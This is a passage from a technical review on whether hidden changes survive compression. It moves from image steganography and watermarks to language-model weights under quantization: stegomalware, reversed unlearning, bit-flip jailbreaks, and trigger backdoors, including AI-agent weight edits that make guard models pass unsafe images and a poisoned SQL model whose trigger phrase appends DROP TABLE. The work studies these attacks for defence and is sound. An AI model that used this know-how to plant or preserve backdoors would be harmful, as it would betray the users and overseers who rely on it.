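Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured a similar failure in DWT-DCT, a more elaborate method that applies a wavelet transform and then a cosine transform, and hides 64 bits in the resulting coefficients. They tested 25 configurations of image watermarks on 85 images, with JPEG at quality 75 as the main test. After compression, the DWT-DCT decoder got 51.8% of the bits right, barely better than guessing, and did not recover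 the whole message from any image.

A closely related method, DWT-DCT-SVD, did far better, with 97.4% of its bits surviving. It adds a singular value decomposition, which describes a block of numbers by the strength of its main patterns. Both methods hide 64 bits, were tested with the same compressor, and change a typical pixel by nearly the same amount, a little under three levels out of 255. The main difference is therefore how the change is arranged. The second method probably did better because it stores each bit in a number that depends on a whole block, while the first alters single coefficients.

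Steganographers have usually worried more about detection than about compression. Adaptive methods such as J-UNIWARD and UERD score each coefficient by how conspicuous a change there would be, and hide the message where the total score is lowest. They assume the file will arrive unaltered. Butora, Puteaux and Bas (2022), in *Errorless Robust JPEG Steganography using Outputs of JPEG Coders*, point out that if the sender has encrypted the message, as is usual, one wrong bit can make all of it unreadable. These methods also use codes in which the receiver computes each message bit from many coefficients, so one altered coefficient can spoil several bits.

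### Jsteg and the order of operations

Even a fragile message can survive JPEG compression if it is inserted after the lossy step. Jsteg, a program from the 1990s, hides data in the coefficients after the encoder has divided and rounded them to integers. It replaces the last binary digit of each integer, skipping those equal to 0 or 1. The rest of the encoding is lossless, so every hidden bit reaches the receiver.

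With a step of 16, the flat-tone coefficient of 37 from the earlier example becomes 2. To hide a 1, Jsteg changes the 2 to a 3, and the receiver unpacks the file and finds the 3. The picture has gone through the same lossy compression as any other JPEG, but Jsteg added the message afterwards. J-UNIWARD and UERD can also embed messages at this stage, which is why they are reliable as long as nobody compresses the picture again.

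Compressing the image again rounds its coefficients after the message has been embedded. The decoder turns the stored 3 back into 48. If a social network then uses a step of 11, it divides 48 by 11, gets 4.36, and stores 4. The last binary digit has changed from 1 to 0, so the receiver reads the wrong bit. If the network uses the same step as the sender, most coefficients return to their old values, but Butora and colleagues observed that a hidden change can cause other coefficients in the same block to change during recompression. A few such errors can easily make a long message fail.

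To judge whether a hidden message survived, we therefore need to know whether any rounding came after the message was embedded, not just that the file underwent lossy compression. The same question arises for a language model, for example when a poisoned adapter is kept separate from its 4-bit base.

### Surviving a social network

Jsteg's receiver fails in the last example because it reads the bit from the stored integer, which is now 4. The dither modulation receiver described earlier uses the sender's step of 16 instead and still reads the bit correctly.

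This works reliably only when the network's step is smaller than the sender's, so senders often start from a low-quality cover. *Robust Steganography with Boundary-Preserving Overflow Alleviation and Adaptive Error Correction* (Cheng, Luo and Yin, 2024) calls such methods "upward robust" because the network's quality setting is higher than the cover's. Other methods can handle a network with equal or lower quality, but they typically need the sender to upload and download trial copies first, which might look suspicious.

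Clipping of out-of-range pixels remains a problem. Cheng and colleagues counted such pixels in 10,000 images and found that they occur most often along the edges of the 8-by-8 blocks. Dither modulation does not guarantee protection against clipping, so senders also use error-correcting codes.

Reed-Solomon codes are a common choice. They add redundant symbols that let the receiver correct errors. GMAS, a scheme often used for comparison, sends 31 symbols for every 15 in the message, so the receiver can correct up to 8 wrong symbols in each group of 31. This roughly doubles the amount of hidden data, and the extra changes to the image make the message easier to detect.

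In *Robust image steganography against lossy JPEG compression based on embedding domain selection*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2023) matched the strength of the error correction to each picture. Their program hides the message with a weak error-correcting code, simulates the network's compression, and tries to read the message back. If more than one bit in 10,000 is wrong, which for a message shorter than 10,000 bits means any error at all, the program switches to a stronger code. If the strongest of the twelve codes is not enough, it moves the message towards higher frequencies, where the quantization steps are larger.

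They then uploaded 60 greyscale images to Facebook, which recompressed them at quality 71. The covers had qualities of 60, 65 and 70, so Facebook's quantization steps were smaller than the senders'. All 60 messages arrived intact. With GMAS, only 50 of 60 did, although an average of just 0.24% of bits were wrong in the worst of the three groups. The sample is small, but the test used Facebook itself rather than a simulation.

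Cheng and colleagues found that a longer error-correcting code increased the error rate in some pictures, mostly smooth ones. The longer message took up more coefficients, including some that were less able to carry it.

### A guarantee from the compressor itself

Butora and colleagues went further by running the actual compressor while hiding the message. Their method fills one of the 64 coefficient positions at a time across the whole image. They call the coefficients in one position a lattice. For each lattice, the sender compresses the picture with the coefficients unchanged, raised by one, and lowered by one. The sender may alter a coefficient in a given direction only if three conditions hold:

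1. If left alone, the coefficient comes out of the compressor with the same value.
2. If altered, it keeps the alteration.
3. Altering it does not disturb any coefficient in a lattice that the sender has already filled.

The sender leaves all other coefficients alone. Some will still change during recompression, but the sender knows their new values in advance and chooses the encoding accordingly. Because a standard JPEG encoder processes each block independently, one run can test the same position in every block. The procedure takes 384 runs, or about ten seconds on a laptop for a 512-by-512 image.

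The tests used greyscale photographs and six message lengths, from 0.1 to 0.6 bits per non-zero coefficient (excluding the flat-tone coefficients). At quality 75, every message survived in full. Two earlier schemes, also designed to resist recompression, preserved no complete message at any length or quality.

| JPEG quality | Complete messages, shortest length | Complete messages, longest length |
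|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100% | 100% |
| 92 | 100% | 99% |
| 95 | 96% | 73% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

The results get worse as the compression gets gentler. At quality 100 the quantization steps are about 1, and Zeng and colleagues' analysis implies that pixel rounding alone would change about one coefficient in twelve. Coarser steps discard more of the picture, but rounding is less likely to change the values that remain. Part of the failure at quality 100 comes from the practical coding method. In a simulation with ideal coding, Butora and colleagues could fit the shortest messages into every image even at that quality. A sender can also test images beforehand and avoid any that would fail.

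Butora and colleagues found that Slack, the workplace messaging service, recompressed JPEG images before delivery, and that its output had exactly the same coefficients and tables as the output of a free program called convert. The results above come from convert, so they also apply to the version of Slack that the researchers examined.

The guarantee assumes that the compressor handles each block independently. Mozjpeg, one of the compressors tested, breaks this assumption. By default, it adjusts some coefficients after rounding to make the file smaller, and its choices in one block can affect another. Some messages therefore failed even though the sender had tested the picture with the same program. In a favourable setting, with the shortest messages and a quality below 95, the message survived in a little over 60% of images, and longer messages survived less often.

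If the network also blurs or sharpens pictures, the sender has to account for neighbouring blocks, and far fewer coefficients qualify. At quality 75, capacity dropped from as much as 1.58 bits per coefficient to less than 0.35, so the guarantee still held, but for much shorter messages.

The same method can score well in one study and badly in another. Duan and colleagues found that a scheme called SSR, which hides bits in the signs of coefficients, had slightly fewer bit errors than their own when both the cover and the recompression were at quality 75. In Butora and colleagues' tests, which also included quality 75, SSR was one of two schemes that never delivered a complete message. Both findings may well be right, because Duan and colleagues used shorter messages and averaged the bit errors, while Butora and colleagues counted an image as a failure if a single bit was wrong. They traced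 SSR's errors to coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, whose signs often change during recompression.

### Watermarks that neural networks learn

Most newer watermarks use two neural networks, one to add the mark and one to read it. Developers train them together and distort the marked images in between, so that the first network learns to make marks the second can still read. JPEG is hard to include in this training because it rounds coefficients, so a small change to one usually leaves the output unchanged and gives the training algorithm no useful gradient. Developers therefore use a smooth approximation of JPEG or, in a method called MBRS, mix real and simulated compression during training.

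This makes learned marks very resistant to JPEG. The table gives results from Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark at quality 75. The pixel change is converted from their measure of image quality. "Recognised" means the decoded bits match the expected message so closely that random bits would match as well less than once in a million tries.

| Method | Bits | Typical pixel change | Bits correct | Whole message intact | Recognised |
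|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWT-DCT | 64 | 2.8 levels | 51.8% | 0% | 1.2% |
| DWT-DCT-SVD | 64 | 2.8 | 97.4% | 57.6% | 95.3% |
| InvisMark | 100 | 0.8 | 91.9% | 0% | 100% |
| PixelSeal, weak setting | 256 | 0.7 | 90.7% | 2.4% | 98.8% |
| PixelSeal, default | 256 | 1.3 | 99.8% | 76.5% | 100% |
| ChunkySeal | 1,024 | 1.5 | 93.4% | 3.5% | 94.1% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

PixelSeal's default setting changes a typical pixel less than half as much as DWT-DCT does, yet it carries four times as many bits and loses almost none of them. So the size of the change alone does not predict survival. Within one method, though, it matters a lot. Reducing PixelSeal's typical change from 1.3 levels to 0.7 cut the share of intact messages from 76.5% to 2.4%.

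InvisMark's marks were much easier to detect than to read exactly. About 8% of the bits were wrong and no message survived whole, but a verifier who knew what to expect could recognise every image. TrustMark-Q recovered every message because it includes an error-correcting code. ChunkySeal's 1,024-bit payload made it less reliable, especially on the smallest photographs, where only 78.9% of its bits were read correctly. Most of the other learned marks also did worst on small photographs, which would make sense if each bit is a sum over many pixels, since a small photograph has fewer pixels to add up.

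The benchmark also included JPEG at qualities 90, 60 and 50. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that all eighteen configurations that had met its entry requirements, which included at least 95% bit accuracy at quality 75, survived the compression tests. But after a crop that kept half the width and half the height, TrustMark-Q (at a slightly stronger setting) fell to 51% bit accuracy, about what guessing would give. Cropping removes part of the picture and shifts the rest without rounding the remaining pixels, so the decoder can no longer locate the mark. WAM, a different mark that predicts for each pixel whether it belongs to a marked area, kept 96.4% of its bits.

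*SynthID-Image* reports a larger test with 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of processing. The researchers set each detector to wrongly flag about 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the harshest settings. They group the results by type of processing, and compression appears to fall under changes to image "quality". At the harshest settings in that group, Google's mark and TrustMark-Q were each detected 99.99% of the time, a version of TrustMark that makes fainter changes about 85%, and InvisMark about 76%. The marks ranked differently under cropping, rotation and other spatial changes, where Google's mark was detected 99.97% of the time and TrustMark-Q about 26%, again at the harshest settings.

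Detection rates mean little unless false alarms are rare. TrustMark's own detector reports a mark whenever its error-correcting code finds a valid message, and random bits are sometimes close enough to a valid message to trigger it. Kazempourradi and colleagues saw false alarms on 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. They saw none when they compared the bits with one expected message instead.

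Training against JPEG has limits. *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* (2026) found that MBRS held up well against JPEG, but its accuracy under several combined distortions was 0.76, compared with 0.83 for the paper's own method. The effect of training also depends on which network is trained. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* examined systems that assign each bit to its own patch of the image and train the decoder separately after fixing the encoder, which adds the mark. Training the decoder on compressed images made it less accurate, even at the compression levels used in training. In those systems, the damage happens before decoding, and a better decoder cannot undo it.

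### Compressors that redraw the picture

A learned codec compresses images with neural networks. One network turns the picture into a compact set of numbers, the codec rounds them, and a second network reconstructs the picture. JPEG also rounds numbers, but they describe fixed wave patterns instead of features learned from many images. The codec's second network can also fill in plausible detail that the file does not contain.

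Some watermarks that survive JPEG fail under learned compression. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark, RivaGAN, an older learned watermark, kept 99.6% of its bits after JPEG at quality 75. *ONRW* (2026) tested RivaGAN on seven learned codecs and found fewer than 70% of its bits correct even at a mild compression setting. The gap is large, although the two studies used different images, so this is not a controlled comparison. In *ONRW*'s tests, DWT-DCT and HiDDeN, an early learned watermark, also fell below 70%. DWT-DCT-SVD and two other methods held up better at mild compression but declined markedly as compression increased.

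Designers can prepare for learned codecs too. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) places its message in the internal representation of an image-generating model. It reports high decoding rates on 1,500 images, both after JPEG at quality 50 and after a learned codec. However, the method changes a typical pixel by about nine levels, compared with about one for PixelSeal, though the image keeps its content.

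Regeneration goes further by adding random noise to the picture and having a generative model reconstruct it. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved that this can remove any invisible mark stored in the pixel values. Such a mark changes the picture only slightly, so with enough noise the result is almost equally likely to have come from the marked or the unmarked original, and no detector can reliably tell which.

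The proof depends on the ratio of mark to noise, like the spread-spectrum calculation in the last section. JPEG adds fairly little noise because it has to preserve the picture. Regeneration can add far more because the generative model then repairs the visible damage, but it is unlikely to restore an invisible mark.

*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* distinguishes the two kinds of loss in a similar way. JPEG weakens the signal, mainly by discarding faint, fine detail, where an invisible mark is easiest to hide. Regeneration replaces the image that carries the signal. JPEG's severity is limited, but regeneration becomes more effective as generative models improve, with no extra effort from the user.

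Later work has made pixel-level marks harder to remove but has not refuted the proof. Google's team reports that its mark survived tests against weak, readily available regeneration models, but it gives no separate figures and does not claim the same for strong ones. *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* improved accuracy by up to 33% over earlier methods on one family of regeneration tests. Other designers tie the mark to the picture's content, where the proof does not apply. A mark that changes what the picture shows could survive a faithful redrawing, but a viewer with the original could see the change.

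### What this predicts for a quantized model

If backdoors behave like hidden messages in images, their survival under quantization should depend on how the attack changes the weights and which differences the quantizer discards. The number of bits saved would be a poor predictor, because a message can be lost at JPEG quality 100 and survive at 75, and a mark that JPEG barely affects can fail under a learned codec that leaves the picture looking just as good.

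Two considerations favour a backdoor's survival under quantization. First, common quantizers keep every weight near its old value, so they are closer to JPEG than to regeneration, which resembles the ideal compressor in the last section. Second, a backdoor is easier to preserve than a hidden file because it only needs to produce one behaviour when the trigger appears. That is more like recognising a mark than recovering 5,000 bits without a mistake, and InvisMark passed the recognition test with 8% of its bits wrong.

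However, nearly every mark that survived JPEG well was designed or trained to withstand compression. Ordinary poisoning of a fine-tuning dataset includes no such preparation for quantization, although an attacker who knows the quantizer in advance could prepare for it, much as Butora and colleagues used a known compressor. Strength also matters, since halving the strength of PixelSeal's well-designed mark ruined most of its messages. We cannot determine from image experiments how large a poisoned model's weight changes are relative to the quantization step.

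## Weight experiments: following a known change through quantization

Researchers have to examine a model's weights to learn how large a hidden change is relative to the quantization step. Several groups have made known changes to the weights and examined how rounding affects those changes. Some hid files in the weights, some trained models to forget part of what they had learned, and some edited a small number of weights to change a model's behavior.

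### Files hidden in weights

Hiding a file in a model's weights is the closest match to hiding a message in a photograph. The simplest method overwrites the lowest-order bits of each weight. In *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023) measured how much data this method can hide. They trained ten kinds of model to sort malware samples into families, then tracked accuracy as they overwrote more low-order bits. In every model, they could overwrite more than half the bits of each weight before accuracy suffered. The capacity ranged from about 7 kilobytes for a simple logistic regression to nearly 45 megabytes for InceptionV3, an image-recognition network.

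Agrawal and colleagues did not quantize these models, but they describe the method as not robust, and arithmetic suggests that quantization would destroy the file. Overwriting the lowest 16 bits of a 32-bit weight of 0.0372 changes its value by at most 0.00024, which is less than a third of the 8-bit step of 0.0008 in the earlier example and about a sixtieth of the 4-bit step. Most weights would round to the same value with or without the hidden data. A 4-bit file also has no room for the digits that the decoder needs. The model's accuracy barely depends on those digits, which is why it can both hold a hidden file and be quantized.

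MaleficNet, a later method, combines spread-spectrum coding with error correction, as robust image watermarks do. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, credit it with better resistance to fine-tuning and pruning (deleting less important weights). They did not test it under rounding, but they tested it against a defence that shuffles parts of a weight matrix without changing what the model computes. In the attention matrices of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, this defence rearranges four blocks. A file that filled the low-order digits of a whole matrix survived only 2% of random shuffles, because every block had to return to its original place. A small MaleficNet message survived 23%, all of which left at least two of the four blocks in place.

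Rounding, by contrast, leaves each weight in place and adds a small error. A spread-spectrum sum averages out such errors, so the earlier formula implies that a MaleficNet message could survive even 4-bit rounding if each bit is spread over enough weights. Wood and Stringer did not measure this.

Wood and Stringer's own method, PermaNet, stores data in the order of a network's neurons. This works because reordering the neurons, along with their connecting weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, apart from tiny numerical errors. Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, has room for 714,470 bytes. They filled this space with an animated picture and some padding, and recovered the picture perfectly from the saved model.

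PermaNet hides a message by reordering weights without changing their values, so there is no small numerical change for rounding to remove. Wood and Stringer nevertheless state that the message would not survive quantization or pruning, because the decoder uses the exact weights to work out a reference order, but they did not measure this. They compared reordered and quantized models only to see how far the outputs drifted from the original's. In TinyLlama, even the worst of five random reorderings changed the outputs less than mild 8-bit quantization did.

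The arrangement probably survives, since rounding doesn't move any neurons, and only the decoder's method of numbering them fails. Wood and Stringer suggest that a more tolerant ordering rule might fix this, much as dither modulation tolerates recompression that defeats Jsteg.

### Unlearning that 4-bit rounding reversed

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Like fine-tuning, it adjusts the weights. If quantization removes the adjustment, the unlearned material should come back.

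Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization can undo unlearning. They applied six versions of two unlearning methods to models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as an example of a bad answer. Four of the six versions added a constraint to protect the model's other abilities, either by training on material the model should keep or by penalizing outputs that differ from the original model's.

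The main test gives the model the start of a passage and scores how closely its continuation matches the real text, from 0 to 100. The results for the novels with round-to-nearest quantization were as follows.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, output penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, output penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
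| NPO, training on kept material | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on kept material | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Averaged over the constrained unlearning methods, models kept 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits did not restore the knowledge. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ, the quantizers that use sample text, preserved the forgetting no better than plain rounding. Unconstrained gradient ascent still scored zero after quantization, but only because it had also destroyed the model's other abilities.

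Rounding seems to have moved these models back towards their earlier state. On the news data, unlearning by gradient ascent, combined with training on kept material, had lowered the model's score on questions it was meant to keep answering from 55.2 to 34.2. After 4-bit rounding, the score rose to 47.7, close to the original model's 48.2 at 4 bits. Noise alone would be unlikely to restore an ability that unlearning had harmed.

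Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the small size of the updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, typically peaks at 0.00001 or less in unlearning, compared with 0.0003 in the training of Llama 3 8B. Unlearning therefore changes the weights so little that most of them round to the same value as before. Zhang and colleagues also claim that a weight change must exceed the quantization step to make a difference. That is too strict, because much smaller changes survive on average when weights are evenly spread within their rounding cells. A small update to billions of weights could therefore keep much of its effect at 4 bits.

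### Why the small updates disappeared

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, make the same point about small updates. They trace much of the reversal to an earlier rounding step in the training software.

Many training programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near 0.0372 the gap is about 0.00024, so if a training step adds 0.00001 to that weight, the result rounds back to the old value every time. Near 0.002 the gap is only 0.000015, so the same step is more than half the gap and changes the weight. At the usual unlearning rate, weights larger than about 0.0039 practically never change, however long the training lasts.

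Yuan and Yuan measured the effect in the program Zhang and colleagues had used and found that 82.9% of the weights were the same after unlearning as before. Five of the seven public unlearning programs they examined stored weights this way by default on a single graphics card.

The weights that do change are the ones close to zero, where small changes are least likely to survive. They tend to start and end within the wide range that a coarse quantizer rounds to zero, so they become zero with or without the change. The same tends to happen to JPEG's faint, fine-detail coefficients.

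To test this explanation, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the program rounded each weight after a training step. They used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve small steps on average. They trained Llama-2-7B on the news data three times with each rounding method. With stochastic rounding, about 92% of the weights now moved. After quantization to FP4, a 4-bit format with an especially wide central region, the verbatim score was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with stochastic rounding. After quantization with GPTQ using one scale per channel, the scores were 19.0 and 0.21.

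These models had also forgotten too much, and their weights had moved further, so Yuan and Yuan repeated the comparison with training stopped earlier. FP4 quantization then raised the verbatim score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points with stochastic rounding. Storing the weights in 32 bits worked about as well as stochastic rounding, although the typical weight change was only 25% larger than in the models with frozen weights. Yuan and Yuan conclude that update size still contributes. In single runs with ordinary rounding, doubling the learning rate nearly removed the FP4 effect.

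The quantizer's settings also matter. In one early-stopped model, GPTQ with one scale per channel had a cell around zero that ran from -0.0049 to 0.0049, wide enough to cover every weight below the 0.0039 cutoff. The verbatim score rose by 10 points. With groups of 64 to 256 weights, the cell was narrower than the cutoff, so some of the moved weights could cross its edge, and the score changed by at most about 2 points. This test used a single training run. A difference in group size may explain why later tests of GPTQ found less recovery than Zhang and colleagues, who did not report theirs.

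Frozen weights only partly explain the recovery of forgotten text, because even the models trained with stochastic rounding recovered some of it under very coarse plain rounding.

### Larger updates, or fewer of them

Other groups have tried to make unlearning survive quantization by changing the update itself. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. For NPO with training on kept material, this reduced the 4-bit verbatim score on the novels from 66.0 to 0.0, but the score on questions the model should still answer also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient ascent, one measure of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantization.

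Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, choose whole layers to update that strongly influence the material to be forgotten and have little effect on the rest. They report better forgetting at 8 and 4 bits than competing methods, and argue that concentrated updates are less likely to be lost in rounding than small, diffuse ones. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) trains the update in a LoRA adapter and merges it into the base model before quantizing. The forgetting survived 4-bit rounding better than with full fine-tuning.

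Ranjan and colleagues' argument appears to conflict with Yuan and Yuan's view that small updates to many weights normally survive. The formula from the theory section suggests a way to reconcile them. For a change of size $r$ in each of $n$ weights, the ratio of effect to rounding noise was $(r/D)\sqrt{12n}$. The quantity $r\sqrt{n}$ is the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares), so for a perfectly matching input the ratio can be written as

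$$\frac{\sqrt{12}\,\lVert u\rVert}{D},$$

where $u$ is the list of changes to one output's weights. Spreading a change of the same overall length over more weights leaves this ratio the same. Concentration would then help only if it made the total change larger, or moved weights that were not stuck near zero.

Another possible explanation for the LoRA result, also an inference, is that merging adds the adapter's accumulated training steps to the base weights all at once. The adapter sums these steps in its own small matrices, and the total may be large enough to change a bfloat16 weight even where each separate step would have been lost to rounding.

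Unlearning by newer methods can survive quantization reasonably well without freezing most of the model. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method whose verbatim score on the news data rose by 4.7 points at 4 bits, but only to 5.8, compared with 20.1 for a model retrained without those articles at the same precision. The score on the novels did not rise. Reversal by quantization is therefore common with particular updates but does not happen in every 4-bit model.

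### Edits to a handful of weights

Unlearning changes weights throughout a model. In *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) flipped only 150 individual bits in 16-bit models to make them answer harmful requests that they had learned to refuse. This is a deliberate change in behaviour that depends on at most 150 weights, though it is not a backdoor because it has no trigger.

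They then quantized the altered models, with one scale per channel, and measured how often the models gave harmful answers.

| Model | Unaltered, 16 bits | Altered, 16 bits | Altered, then INT8 | Altered, then INT4 | Unaltered, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 84.9% | 84.3% | 39.6% | 16.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.7% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 62.3% | 8.2% |

Eight-bit rounding had almost no effect on the change, while four-bit rounding weakened it without undoing it. At four bits, Llama kept about a third of the increase in harmful answers and Phi about two thirds, measured against the unaltered models at the same precision. Zahran and colleagues did not report how well the altered 4-bit models handled ordinary tasks, so general damage to the models may account for some of the drop.

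Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested edits that did have a trigger. The target was a short marker word, and a score of 1 meant the model produced it exactly. Tanveer rounded the weights of six edited models, using one scale per matrix. None of the scored 4-bit outputs contained the exact target, and every score was 0.

That result is less decisive than it sounds because only three of the six models had produced the target before rounding, so rounding could not have removed it from the others. The edit had already ruined one of those three, Phi-4-mini. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had risen from 33 to almost 10,900. Only Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-3B are therefore useful cases. At 8 bits, Llama's score was also 0, while Phi-2 scored 0.7, which under Tanveer's scoring rule means it produced the first two thirds of the target.

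Tanveer did not measure whether the rounded models could still do ordinary work. One outlier can ruin a matrix that has only a single scale, so the marker could be missing either because rounding erased the edit or because it broke the model. Tanveer also cautions that these were simulated round trips, not tests of GPTQ, AWQ or GGUF files, and does not count a target as removed if it was absent to begin with.

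### Backdoors in vision-language models

Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) did measure clean behaviour in *TrojanMaxxing*. They had two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, edit the weights of models that take both images and text, to make a faint pattern in the image trigger a target behaviour. ShieldGemma 2 and QwenGuard, which screen images for unsafe content, were meant to rate the image as safe. PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which read text in documents, were meant to answer "1337".

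The researchers quantized the edited models with the widely used bitsandbytes library and tested each on 50 samples. The table gives the ASR and the share of clean inputs on which the edited model agreed with an unedited model at the same precision. A dash marks a model too broken for its ASR to be meaningful. Before quantization, every ASR was 100% and agreement was at least 97%.

| Model and editing agent | 4-bit ASR | 4-bit agreement | 8-bit ASR | 8-bit agreement |
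|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2, Opus | 100% | at least 98% | 100% | 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2, Mythos | – | 62% | 3% | 89% |
| QwenGuard, Opus | 0% | 98% | – | 0% |
| QwenGuard, Mythos | – | 0% | – | 5% |
| PaliGemma, Opus | 96% | 74% | 0% | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL, Opus | 0% | 78% | 0% | 2% |

Opus's backdoor in ShieldGemma 2 remained intact at both precisions. Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that quantization either leaves a backdoor intact or destroys the model's usefulness. Most of the table fits this conclusion, but Opus's edit to QwenGuard is an exception. At 4 bits, the backdoor stopped working while the model still matched its unedited counterpart on 98% of clean inputs. This is the outcome a defender would want, but the evidence is thin because there were only 50 samples. A backdoor score of zero can also be misleading. At 4 bits, Qwen2-VL no longer answered "1337", but the trigger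 still corrupted every answer.

Oddly, 8-bit quantization did more harm than 4-bit quantization to three of the four models that Opus edited. The unedited models worked at both precisions, so the edits must be responsible. A likely reason is that the edits include some unusually large weights. Dabholkar and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they report that an AI auditor found such outliers in the edited models. The 4-bit formats in bitsandbytes confine an outlier's effect to a small block of weights, while the library's 8-bit method shares a scale across a whole row and also rounds the layer's inputs. One oversized weight could therefore do more damage at 8 bits than at 4.

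### Size, spread and location

The next table compares the changes themselves. "Held" means that the altered behaviour was about as strong after rounding as before.

| Change | Weights changed | Where | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, Llama-2-7B | about 17% | near-zero weights | Held | Mostly reversed |
| Bit flips, Llama-3.2-3B | at most 150 | many layers | Held | Weakened |
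| ShieldGemma 2, Opus | 632,831 | final layers | Held | Held |
| ShieldGemma 2, Mythos | 13,829 | image encoder | Mostly lost | Model failed |
| QwenGuard, Opus | 712,463 | early language layers | Model failed | Lost, model intact |
| Marker word, Phi-2 | 6,092 | input and output word matrices | Partly lost | Lost, model untested |

The number of weights changed poorly predicts whether the effect survives quantization. Changes to at most 150 weights kept their effect at 8 bits, while an edit to more than 700,000 did not. Unlearning changed over a billion weights and mostly failed at 4 bits.

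The size of each change is also not enough to predict whether it survives quantization. In Phi-2, the typical edited weight moved by about 0.0044, calculated from the overall length Tanveer reports. In Yuan and Yuan's early-stopped models with frozen weights, the typical change was about 0.00009. The Phi-2 edit was about fifty times larger per weight, yet its target also disappeared at 4 bits. However, Tanveer used a much cruder quantizer, so the two results are not directly comparable.

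Location has the best experimental support, because Yuan and Yuan varied the storage rule while keeping the model, data and quantizer the same. The formula above helps separate location from size. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and GPTQ's per-channel step of about 0.0098, the typical changes in the early-stopped models give a ratio of about 2.0 with frozen weights and 2.5 with 32-bit storage. The verbatim score rose by 11 points with frozen weights and did not rise with 32-bit storage, a larger difference than size alone would predict from such similar ratios. The calculation is rough because GPTQ's errors are not independent, but it suggests that the crowding near zero caused most of the damage.

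Whether a direct edit survives quantization may depend as much on the target behaviour as on the weights. ShieldGemma 2 only has to favour one of two answers, and a large change in the final layers leaves little room for later errors to build up. QwenGuard has to produce a whole formatted reply, which one wrong word can spoil. Zahran and colleagues counted any harmful answer as a success, while Tanveer required an exact string. None of these studies varied the target while holding the edit fixed, so this too is an inference.

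Learning rate is the most direct link to backdoors learned from poisoned data, because ordinary fine-tuning often uses rates at least ten times higher than unlearning does. Under Yuan and Yuan's formula, a rate of 0.0001 raises the bfloat16 cutoff from 0.0039 to about 0.031. Nearly 90% of the weights in a layer with a standard deviation of 0.02 could then move, and many would lie well outside the cell around zero. When Yuan and Yuan ran unlearning at that rate, the verbatim score after FP4 quantization was 0.00. A backdoor trained at a similar rate should therefore be much harder for 4-bit rounding to erase than the small updates that Zhang and colleagues studied.

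## The direct test: trojaned text-to-SQL models loaded at 8 and 4 bits

Hussain and colleagues tested backdoors that code models had learned from poisoned data, unlike any of the weight changes in the previous section. They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, CodeLlama and Llama-2, to turn English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They poisoned the training data so that a certain phrase would make the models write SQL that deletes a table. Loading the fine-tuned models at 8 bits hardly affected the attack. At 4 bits, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 56% for CodeLlama but barely changed for Llama-2.

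CodeLlama's drop looks like partial erasure of the backdoor, but there are other possible explanations. One is that the quantizer never changed the weights in which the model had learned the backdoor.

### Training a model to delete tables

Hussain and colleagues used a public collection of 78,577 examples, each containing a question, the SQL code that defines the relevant table, and a query that answers the question. They trained on 62,861 of them and poisoned a random half. In the poisoned examples, the words "Would it be within your Purview to UNEARTH" come before the question, and the answer ends with an extra command, DROP TABLE followed by the table's name, which deletes the table and its data if run.

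Llama-2-7b is a general-purpose model. CodeLlama-7b started from Llama 2's weights and was trained further on 500 billion tokens (short fragments of text), 85% of them from code. Hussain and colleagues added rank-16 LoRA adapters to the four attention matrices in every layer of each model, about 16.8 million trained parameters, or 0.25% of the model. Each model was trained for 200 steps of 128 examples, so it was trained on at most 25,600 examples, about two fifths of the training set.

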